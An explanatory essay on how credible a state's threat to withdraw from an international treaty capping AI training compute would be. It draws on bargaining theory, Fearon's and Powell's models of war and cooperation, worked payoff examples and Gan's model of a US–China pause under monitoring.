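# The credibility of states' threats to withdraw from agreements limiting AI training

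## What a training limit is and what a threat to leave it means

An agreement limiting AI training would be a treaty under which governments ban or supervise the largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but none is in force. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an understanding about military decisions, not the size of training runs (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Any judgement about how a government would behave under a training treaty therefore has to be inferred from theory, other treaties and the technology itself.

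A government that has joined a treaty limiting AI training might announce that it will leave. Whether the other members should believe it depends on what the treaty limits and exactly what the government is threatening to do.

### Why the proposals limit computing power

Training is the stage at which computers repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its data. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation is called a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by twenty-four zeros.

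Proposals use both totals, measured in FLOP, and speeds, measured in FLOP per second. Speed is usually compared with that of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that sixteen H100s, working at a lower precision and at half their capacity, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in a little over a day if they worked together without further loss of efficiency. So a cap on total FLOP restrains a government with many chips only while that government chooses to respect it.

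Limiting what a model can do would make more sense, and Scher and colleagues would prefer it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, estimate the FLOP in advance. Computing power also leaves physical traces, because frontier models (the most capable of their day) need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that a single company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Training data and algorithms have no comparable bottleneck.

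Computing power is still only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would yield roughly what 9 × 10^24 yields today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Developers can also work around a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, from an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more computation on inference (running the model after training). The compute thresholds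 already in law, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, have the same gap, and they impose extra duties on developers that cross them rather than banning the training.

For these reasons, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving under an agreement, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* models as an upper limit on training compute. A government has less to gain by leaving if it can get better models within the limit. But its rivals are also improving under the limit, at a pace it may not be able to see, and this gives it a reason to leave.

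### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI published the draft, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. It would prohibit states from carrying out or permitting any training run above 10^24 FLOP.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need no permission. Before a run starts, the state must report it, with all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both agree in writing. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many of these are freely downloadable, so a treaty could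 not recall them but could forbid large changes to them.

Two rules make these limits harder to evade. Developers must count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format they use, whichever gives the higher figure, so that lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility. A group with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need about two years, as noted above, to reach the banned level. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because progress there would make the cap less effective, but research is harder to observe than a data centre.

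The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the computation used to train some models that were already public when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three others name a figure. Bans begin at 10^25 in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 in one by Miotti and colleagues and another by Aguirre. A limit of 10^27 would let a country's companies train a model with two hundred times the computation of gpt-oss-120B. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to stop training models of a size they already train, so membership would be a burden on their government from the first day.

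These suggestions come from a research group, which describes its numbers as best guesses and concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

A training limit can also be temporary, as in Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, another research group. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Leaving that agreement would mean restarting development before 2040.

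### Refusing, leaving and cheating

A government that wants to train beyond a limit can stay out of the agreement, leave it openly, or break it in secret. People probably confuse these options because all three can lead to the same large training run, but each puts other governments in a very different position.

On 8 September 2026, Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, in a remark reported by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. He was refusing to join an agreement. Other governments may learn something about American preferences from such a refusal, but it is poor evidence of how Washington would treat an agreement it had signed.

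A state withdraws by openly telling the other parties that it is leaving, usually some time in advance (twelve months in the MIRI draft), after which its obligations end. Finke distinguishes withdrawals that come after an agreement has achieved its purpose from those that come before. If everyone agreed that advanced AI had become safe to build, ending the limits would be a success. Threats to withdraw concern leaving before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

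A covert violation is a secret breach by a state that remains a member. The state might hide a data centre, or disguise a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, while still benefiting from other members' restraint. Scher and colleagues point out that their methods for detecting secret breaches do not prevent open ones. Against open defiance, whether or not the state has given formal notice, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

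Refusing to join an agreement, withdrawing from it and secretly breaking it differ in what the other governments know. They never relied on a state that refused to join to limit its training. A state that withdraws gives them warning, so they can lift their own limits in response, whereas they can't respond to cheating they don't know about. Where nobody can check compliance, a government that only wants a bigger model can therefore cheat secretly instead of withdrawing, and any assessment of a threat to withdraw has to take that option into account.

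### Two threats that sound alike

Suppose a treaty caps AI training but doesn't provide for inspections. One government announces that it will leave unless the treaty adds verification. Another announces that it will leave if anyone cheats. Both are threats to withdraw, but the first government wants to change the treaty, while the second wants others to comply with it.

Verification is how one state establishes whether another is complying, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can do this. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verification of a training limit into three tasks: checking that declared chips are not used for anything forbidden, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding undeclared chips.

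The government that demands verification has tied its threat to something everyone can see, which is whether the others accept inspectors by a certain date. The others also appear able to meet the demand, since Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. If verification were impossible, threatening to leave unless it was added would just be announcing a departure. States could still disagree about how much verification is enough. Inspectors in declared data centres are easy to observe, but it is harder to be sure that no undeclared data centre exists, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that part of the job to become intractable first as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls. A government could therefore go on calling its condition unmet long after its partners believed they had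 met it.

A government may sincerely threaten to leave the treaty if others cheat, but the treaty gives it no way to find out whether they are cheating. It can therefore act only on suspicion, and may leave a partner that was complying or stay with one that was not. A state considering cheating understands this too, so it has less to fear from the threat.

Total ignorance of cheating is an extreme case. Even under a treaty without inspections, states still have satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence tools, known in arms control as national technical means, and insiders sometimes talk. How well a threat to withdraw deters cheating depends heavily on how much these sources can reveal about a forbidden training run, which is a technical question.

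### What makes a threat credible

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would prefer to carry it out once its condition is met. A sincere threat may not be credible, because a leader who fully intends to leave may later find that staying is the better choice. Gan applies this kind of test in a formal model of a pause between two rival AI powers. In the model, a government that discovers its rival's secret advance in time restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk.

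A threat to leave if others cheat can be less credible when the government making it doesn't know whether they are cheating. In an invented example, a government values membership at 10 if the others comply and 2 if they cheat, and values being outside the agreement at 5. If it knew the others were cheating, it would leave, since 5 is better than 2, and its threat would be credible. If it has only an estimate, *p*, of the chance that they are cheating, membership is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*, which is less than 5 only when *p* exceeds five-eighths. A government that puts the chance at 30 per cent therefore stays, even if its partners are in fact cheating.

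The same calculation applies to the demand for verification. If the others refuse, the government still has its earlier doubts, and with these numbers it prefers to leave only if it already put the probability of cheating above about 63 per cent. The refusal could itself raise that estimate, since an honest partner has less reason to object to inspectors, though it may have military or commercial secrets to protect. The example also oversimplifies by holding the value of leaving fixed, because a rival that has trained in secret for a year lowers that value as well as the value of staying.

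Four factors change these numbers for a real government. One is its outside option, which is what it expects to get if it leaves: the gains from unrestricted training, the danger from rivals who may then drop their own limits, and the damage to its reputation. Finke considers reputational damage the main reason to comply when no state can switch off another's chips. The leading country and the one behind it may value leaving differently.

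The better a state can detect cheating, the more accurately it can estimate whether other states are complying. If it can't detect cheating, it can't make its withdrawal depend on what those states actually do.

Readiness to resume training also affects the credibility of a threat to leave, because a government that leaves without chips, power and staff gives up the agreement's protection before it gets anything in return. The MIRI draft lets existing chips stay in use for permitted work, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a state could therefore move quickly if it broke away.

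Domestic politics also matter. A leader who makes a public threat and backs down may face a political backlash at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. Companies, legislatures and voters may also push for leaving or staying for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone cheated.

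## How bargaining theory tests a threat to leave

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties with partly conflicting interests reach agreements, and why they sometimes fail to. Economists and political scientists developed it to study wage disputes, trade talks and wars, but much of their work applies directly to a treaty limiting AI training. They judge a threat to leave by whether leaving would still be the better choice for the party that made the threat after it had failed.

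In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling doubted that bargainers can often bind themselves to a position just by announcing it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share his doubt in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). If a player could commit itself to accepting nothing below a certain share, the other player could do no better than take the rest, and almost any division might result. Since such commitments are hard to make, an opponent can ignore a "final" offer unless the player who made it would gain by carrying out the threat. Game theorists build this test into subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every threat must still be worth carrying out when the time comes to act on it.

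Schelling answered that a state can change its own situation so that backing down becomes impossible or too damaging. The political scientist Dan Reiter lists Cold War examples of this tactic, called "tying hands", including signing binding alliance treaties and giving computers the ability to start a war. Under a training treaty, a legislature could pass a law that automatically ends the country's membership if inspections haven't begun by a certain date. The law would tie the government's hands only if it was hard to repeal, and then the country would have to leave even if leaving had become a mistake.

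### When an exit option changes the deal

The standard model of bargaining has two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. A pound received next round is worth only a fraction δ of a pound received now. If both players are equally patient, they agree at once, and the player who makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the sum while the other gets δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the shares are about 53 and 47 per cent.

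Suppose the second player can now leave after refusing an offer and collect a fixed payment elsewhere. A payment worth 30 per cent of the sum does not change the deal, as Binmore and colleagues explain, because the second player would rather go on bargaining for its 47 per cent and both players know it. If the payment is worth 60 per cent, the first player has to offer 60 per cent and keep 40. This is the outside-option principle: an exit option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the player would get by staying, and then the player gets no more than the option is worth.

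Economists had often instead treated each side's outside payment as a guaranteed minimum and split whatever was left. In the same example, if the second player's exit is worth only 30 per cent, that method gives it 65 per cent (its 30, plus half of the remaining 70). Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions in a laboratory in *An outside option experiment*, and the outside-option principle performed well by comparison.

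Bargaining also depends on what the parties receive while they argue. In the model, two people dividing a sum get nothing until they agree. When a government demands inspections under an existing treaty, it and its partners remain members during the dispute. The partners keep receiving the treaty's benefits, so they lose little from delay. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, separate two reasons bargainers have for settling, impatience and the risk that talks will break down. Partners who are comfortable with an uninspected treaty have no reason to be impatient, so the demand puts pressure on them only if they think the government might leave.

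The timing of exit can matter too. In the model above, a player must hear an offer and refuse it before leaving, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a player can leave as soon as the other side has refused its offer, as traders might when they deal by telephone. That version has several equilibria, which differ in whether the other side treats "this is my final offer" as credible, and the model doesn't determine which one will occur. A treaty with a notice period seems closer to the first model, since the partners can still make an offer after a government has announced its departure. So even a formal notice of withdrawal may be a move in the negotiation.

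### A worked example

In the previous section's invented example, leaving the agreement was worth 5. Many governments would expect something worse from an unrestricted race, so suppose that leaving is worth −5. Staying is worth 10 if the rival complies and −20 if it cheats. If *p* is again the estimated chance of cheating, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. Leaving is better only if 10 − 30*p* is below −5, which requires *p* to exceed 0.5.

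Other losses change this threshold. If the government would also lose 3 in reputation or trade by leaving, leaving is worth −8 and *p* must exceed 0.6. Without that loss, if the government has threatened publicly to leave and would lose 2 at home by backing down, staying is worth 8 − 30*p* and the threshold falls to about 0.43. With both losses, it is about 0.53. In general, the threshold is (15 + *k* − *a*)/30, where *k* is the loss in reputation or trade from leaving and *a* is the audience cost, the loss at home from backing down.

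Suppose the government puts the chance of cheating at 30 per cent and demands inspections. Its membership is now worth 1. Inspections that prevented all cheating would raise this to 10, and inspections that only exposed cheating would raise it to 5.5, because the government could stay with an honest partner and leave a dishonest one. The government therefore has good reason to want verification, and its anger at being without it may be real. But if the others refuse, its threat is a bluff, and it will stay, because staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth −5. To make the threat credible at this level of suspicion, the government would need an audience cost above 6, three times the figure used above.

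But a refusal would itself raise the estimated chance that the partner is cheating, and would raise it more if honest partners rarely refuse. Suppose a cheater would always refuse inspectors and an honest partner would refuse one time in five. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a refusal raises the estimate from 30 per cent to 68 per cent, and leaving becomes the better choice. If honest partners refuse three times in five, the estimate rises only to 42 per cent and the government still stays. The dividing line is at about 43 per cent. A threat to leave over a refusal can therefore be credible even when present suspicions don't justify leaving, if refusing inspectors is strong evidence of cheating.

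History suggests that refusing inspections often isn't a sign that a state plans to cheat. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, traces the Soviet Union's objections to on-site inspections in the 1950s, which it rejected, to the fear that American inspectors would spy. Khrushchev, speaking to the American diplomat Averell Harriman, compared the inspectors to a mouse that no one can stop from going for the cheese. A state that is complying with an AI training treaty could refuse inspections for the same reason.

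### When the race itself is the danger

The government in the example so far dislikes an open race but expects to survive it. Some people who want a training limit believe that a race would be ruinous for everyone, even the leader. If an open race and a cheating rival are both worth −30, staying is worth 10 − 40*p*, which is never less than −30 because *p* cannot exceed 1. Even a government certain that its rival is cheating then gains nothing by leaving, so it cannot credibly threaten to rejoin the race. The governments most attached to a training limit may be in this position. They would need some other penalty, such as the export controls, sanctions and force on which the MIRI draft relies.

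A government may consider the danger exaggerated, in which case the earlier threshold of 0.5 still applies to it. Its threat is also harder to resist if its partners fear a race. In Fearon's 1998 model, the state that loses less from non-cooperation is more powerful on that issue. Every government therefore has a reason to appear less worried about AI than it is. But a leader who warned of catastrophe to get the treaty signed will find it awkward to threaten a return to racing.

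Suppose instead that a government thinks the ruinous view and the milder one in the first example are equally likely. Leaving is then worth −17.5 and staying is worth 10 − 35*p*, so the government would leave if *p* exceeded about 0.79. Its threat is credible again, but only if it is nearly sure that the others are cheating.

Relative position could have a similar effect. A government might think a race disastrous and still prefer it to a rival winning in secret. If a cheating rival is worth −40 and an open race −30, the threshold is 0.8. Fearon argues that concern for relative gains explains a failure to cooperate when leaders fear that a rival will later use its advantage for military threats or economic extortion. Many supposed relative-gains problems in trade talks are just ordinary bargaining, in which each side wants the better half of the deal. The fear of coercion seems more plausible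 with a technology that might decide military power than with tariffs.

These replies show that the threat could still be credible in principle, but the last two hold only if the government thinks cheating is about four times as likely as compliance. Without inspections, it would rarely have grounds for that much confidence.

### What words and costly acts can reveal

The other members don't know which set of numbers describes the government threatening them. They can't find out by asking, because the government would have the same reason to claim to be resolved whether or not it was.

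*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models a state that chooses how much to demand from another, which can fight or give in. Before the demand, the second state may announce anything it likes about what it would fight for, and the announcement has no direct effect on either state's payoff. Economists call such announcements cheap talk. If tough announcements brought smaller demands, every state would make them, including those that would never fight. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and (leaving aside equilibria in which it picks its demands at random) demands the same amount whatever it hears.

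Fearon's main illustration is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia would say the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

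A government that says it will leave a training treaty faces the same disbelief. Still, cheap talk can be informative. Fearon notes exceptions, such as when states meet often enough in similar disputes to build a reputation. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes another, in which a threat changes what other states think the speaker intends, and they may respond in ways that hurt it. States know this and threaten anyway when they are resolved enough, so the threat conveys information. If a government hints that it might quit a training treaty, its partners may start reserving chips or planning their own large training runs, and a government that meant to stay would not want to provoke that. But Trager also finds that war can occur because resolved states choose not to reveal their resolve. A government that has decided to leave might likewise keep quiet until it is ready,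 so an absence of threats is not very reassuring.

A government can give stronger evidence that it would leave by doing something a bluffer would avoid. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can tie their hands, so that they will suffer later if they don't follow through, most often because their own public will punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending money now, for example to mobilise troops.

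Tied hands lower the threshold at which leaving becomes attractive, as the audience cost of 2 did in the example. A sunk cost doesn't change that threshold, because the money is gone whether the government leaves or stays. It can only reveal what kind of government would spend the money. Suppose inspections would prevent all cheating and so raise the value of membership to 10. A government with *p* at 0.3 would gain 9 from them, since it would otherwise stay at 1. A government with *p* at 0.6 would gain 15, since it would otherwise leave at −5. If the only way to win inspections is to spend 12 on a demonstration, the resolved government, with *p* at 0.6, will pay and the bluffing one, with *p* at 0.3, won't.

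Real actions rarely fit only one type. Keeping a large reserve of chips and power ready, for example, costs money and also makes leaving more attractive. If the reserve raised the value of leaving from −5 to −1, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.37. Partners might find the threat more credible but also trust the government less, because it could use the same reserve for secret training.

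Costly signals can also backfire, as Fearon's 1995 article points out. Suppose the government with *p* at 0.3 makes such loud promises to its public that backing down would reduce its payoff by 7. Staying is now worth −6 and leaving −5, so the threat is credible. If the partners still refuse, because they have secrets to protect or didn't believe the promises, the government leaves and gets −5, whereas it would have stayed and got 1 if it had said nothing.

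### Promises that states cannot bind themselves to keep

Fearon's 1995 article describes a second reason why states fight when a settlement would suit them both, which is that neither can trust the other to keep to it. He compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which can arise even if each side knows exactly what the other wants. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

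Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when a commitment problem is serious enough to break a deal. Two states share a stream of benefits. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys part of it. One state is weak now and will be stronger next year. To prevent an attack today, the weak state must promise its rival a good share of the future benefits, but its rival can foresee that it will want to take some of them back once it is strong. The deal fails if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states save by not fighting.

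In the simplest version, the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the benefits. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the declining state attacks when the shift is more than 25 percentage points, while smaller shifts leave room for a deal.

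A training limit might create such a shift by holding back the leading country while the second catches up. The leader may then prefer to quit while it is ahead, because the follower can't commit to being generous once it has caught up. In that case, the leader's threat is credible even if nobody has cheated. But Powell's condition depends on how fast power shifts, so a lead that shrinks gradually over ten years is less dangerous to an agreement than one about to vanish after a breakthrough in algorithms.

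States that negotiate the size of the limit are also bargaining over future power, much as they do when they bargain over a mountain pass. Fearon showed in an earlier model that a state will make a long series of concessions without fighting if each makes it only slightly weaker. Powell finds that fighting breaks out if a single concession causes a large enough jump in power. With a fifth of the benefits at stake in the fighting, the jump must again be at least 25 points. An exception that let one country train a somewhat larger AI model could be harmless, or it could give that country a decisive capability. Neither side can be sure which, because an AI model's abilities are hard to predict.

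Better information doesn't always save an agreement. Powell criticises accounts of war that treat uncertainty as the whole problem, citing the 1930s. Britain moved towards war as it became surer that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give, not because it had misjudged what would satisfy him. Similarly, if inspectors found a hidden data centre, a partner's estimate of the chance of cheating would rise, say from 30 per cent to near certainty, and its threat to leave would suddenly become credible.

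### Leaving in return

A government might not need to leave an agreement if the threat of leaving deters its partner from cheating. Fearon models this as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better at any given moment by cheating, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. He assumes a severe rule called the "grim trigger", under which both sides stop cooperating for good if either is ever caught cheating. Detection takes time, and the cheating side profits until it is caught.

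The rule works if cheating would be detected soon enough. Let *v* be a state's yearly gain from mutual compliance, *a* its yearly gain from undetected cheating, *c* its yearly loss once cooperation has collapsed, and *r* the yearly rate at which it discounts the future. The state complies if the delay before detection is no longer than ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *v*)]/*r* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the earlier values are yearly, so that *v* is 10 and *c* is 5, and that *a* is 20. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threat of reciprocal exit deters cheating if the partner would discover it within about nine years. At 50 per cent, which might describe leaders who expect the technology or their own hold on power to change quickly, the limit is less than two years.

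The condition has to hold for every member, and a state that got poor terms is more tempted to cheat. If compliance brought it only 4 a year, its limit at the lower discount rate would be about four and a half years instead of nine. Fearon finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce for this reason.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, comfortably met these requirements. Each superpower could easily see whether the other had resumed testing and could then resume its own, and Fearon calls the treaty "straightforwardly self-enforcing". Secret AI training is harder to detect because it produces no fallout. If a state can never detect such training, the delay before it responds is endless, and its threat to leave doesn't deter cheating, even if the threat is sincere.

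Leaving also hurts the state that leaves, whose yearly payoff falls from a possible 10 to −5. Once the cheat has been caught and offers to stop, both sides would do better to keep the agreement. A potential cheat can foresee this and may doubt that its partner would leave for good. A threat of temporary suspension is easier to believe. With the same numbers, a year of undetected cheating gains the cheat an extra 10, but a year of open racing afterwards leaves it 15 worse off than compliance would, so a one-year suspension would be enough to deter it. Fearon chose the grim trigger for convenience and says that none of his main results depends on it. With AI, however, a suspended limit can't simply be restored, because the models trained in the meantime still exist.

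Repeated dealings can't sustain an agreement if a single breach can end the game. The gunslingers can't keep the peace by promising to retaliate, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot first can't shoot back. Similarly, if one secret training run could give a state a permanent and decisive advantage, its partners' threats to leave afterwards would be empty. Their threats would still have force if the run gave only a temporary lead that they could close.

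### A long future makes bargaining harder

A state that cares about later years has more to lose when cooperation collapses, and political scientists had generally concluded that this makes cooperation more likely. In a 1998 article, Fearon argued that caring about the future can also make an agreement harder to reach. States have to settle the terms before they can enforce them, and the longer they expect those terms to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better ones.

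He models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way and both lose by waiting. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay is one year, and the two sides have about a 63 per cent chance of settling within the first year. Halving the discount rate doubles the average delay to two years and lowers that chance to about 39 per cent.

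Fearon reads part of the early Cold War this way. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whose work Fearon discusses, thinks instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could have reached, which would mean they were not holding out for a deal.

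The same model covers attempts to reopen an agreement, including threats to stop cooperating unless the terms improve. Fearon's examples are the trade wars that the United States threatened in order to win better access to foreign markets. He notes that the war of attrition begins only once the parties have stopped cooperating and are suffering losses. A state that endures those losses shows that it can withstand having no agreement. A government that demands inspections while remaining in the treaty hasn't yet suffered such losses, so other states learn much less from its persistence.

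A permanent treaty gives its members more to lose by cheating, but more reason to stand firm in a dispute over inspections. In Fearon's model, states settle faster when the benefits of cooperation are temporary. That favours fixed-term limits, such as the five-year pause in Plan A, though members of a short agreement have less to lose by cheating near its end.

The model also implies that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. If governments did sign a training limit they could not verify, some may never have expected it to bind anyone, and a threat to leave would not frighten those members much.

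## Formal models of a pause between rival AI powers

Fearon's condition gives the longest delay before detection that still deters cheating, and that maximum stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts. In a pause on AI training, it would probably shrink, because countries that keep adding chips could use them to cheat faster. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of a two-country pause around this problem. Of the models published so far, it probably comes closest to addressing whether a government would act if it discovered that its rival had secretly broken a training limit.

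### How long a lead lasts

The model has a leader and a follower. Its scale of AI capability runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already worked out. In the main example, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and relies increasingly on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it was six months behind.

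Gan gives a formula for a simpler case in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, the catch-up time is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead. Catching up takes twice as long as the lead when *u* is about 3.9, and one and a half times as long when *u* is 1.4. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in a time equal to the lead.

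Gan calculated the diffusion rate rather than measuring it. It is the rate that fits both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A.

### The bargain over monitoring

At a review date the leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, the average number of findings per month that monitors would make if a country were cheating. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides privately whether to pause or to advance in secret. When only one of them cheats, the monitors may not discover it in time, but their findings are always true and public. The country that complied can then restart its development or keep waiting.

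A country gets *C* if both pause, *R* if both race, *T* if it cheats and its rival does not respond, and *S* if it waits while its rival advances. Gan assumes that *T* > *C* > *R* > *S*, the ordering of a prisoners' dilemma, and sets the values at 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6. These figures rest on the assumptions that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the future is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Gan says that there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control.

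Let *w* be the number of months in which a finding is still useful. Cheating doesn't pay if *m* is at least ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] measures the temptation to cheat. If a unit of monitoring costs η, a country will agree to pay for it only if η*m* is no more than *C* − *R*, its gain from cooperating. Cooperation is therefore possible when

ξ/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

for both countries, using the larger left-hand side and the smaller right-hand side if they differ. In words, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating.

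In the main example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and η is 27, so neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month. At the start, when *w* is 12 months, deterrence requires only 0.032 a month. Monitoring this light would catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time, but that is enough because a country that gets caught ends up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it could have had. A government that wanted to protect itself from a secret advance, and not only deter its rival from attempting one, would need much more monitoring.

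Passing the test doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If each government expects the other to cheat, both still do better by cheating.

### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is training frontier models. Since quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, research capacity doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has twice the research capacity it had at the beginning, so it catches up faster than if it had cheated from the start.

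| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.699 |

When there is less time to respond, the monitors have to work faster, and the extra cost reduces the gain from cooperating. The two sides of the condition are equal when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, which happens at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, more than three times as long.

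Gan finds ways to keep cooperation possible for longer. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the simulated chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying that cut to the assumed 10 per cent chance raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, and cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the matched safety research, extends this to month 31.8. The game also stops applying at that point, because a country that cheated then could not catch up before the pause ended on schedule. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start.

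### What counts as a response

In Gan's model, a government responds when it decides to restart frontier development after a true and public finding that the other country has advanced in secret. A government that restarts has left the pause in practice, but the model has no announcement, notice period or legal withdrawal. A government also cannot leave openly while its rival is complying. The closest it can come is to refuse the monitoring terms at a review date.

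The model therefore mainly tests the threat to leave if the other side cheats. This threat is credible in the main example because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. A government that restarts would recover control worth 1.2, allowing for the chance of not surviving the race, while the added cost and danger of racing would come to 0.8.

The same payoffs can be used to examine a threat to leave unless the others accept verification, although Gan doesn't do this. Without monitoring, *m* is zero and no finding ever arrives, so each country does better by cheating whatever the other does. If a government could also leave openly, and its rival responded by racing, leaving would bring it 1.0. Cheating would bring it 3.2 if the rival was complying and 1.0 if it wasn't, so a government willing to cheat never gains by leaving. A government that refuses to cheat, perhaps because its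 courts or its press would expose it, gets 2.5 by staying if its rival complies and 0.6 if its rival cheats. It prefers to leave only if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above about 79 per cent.

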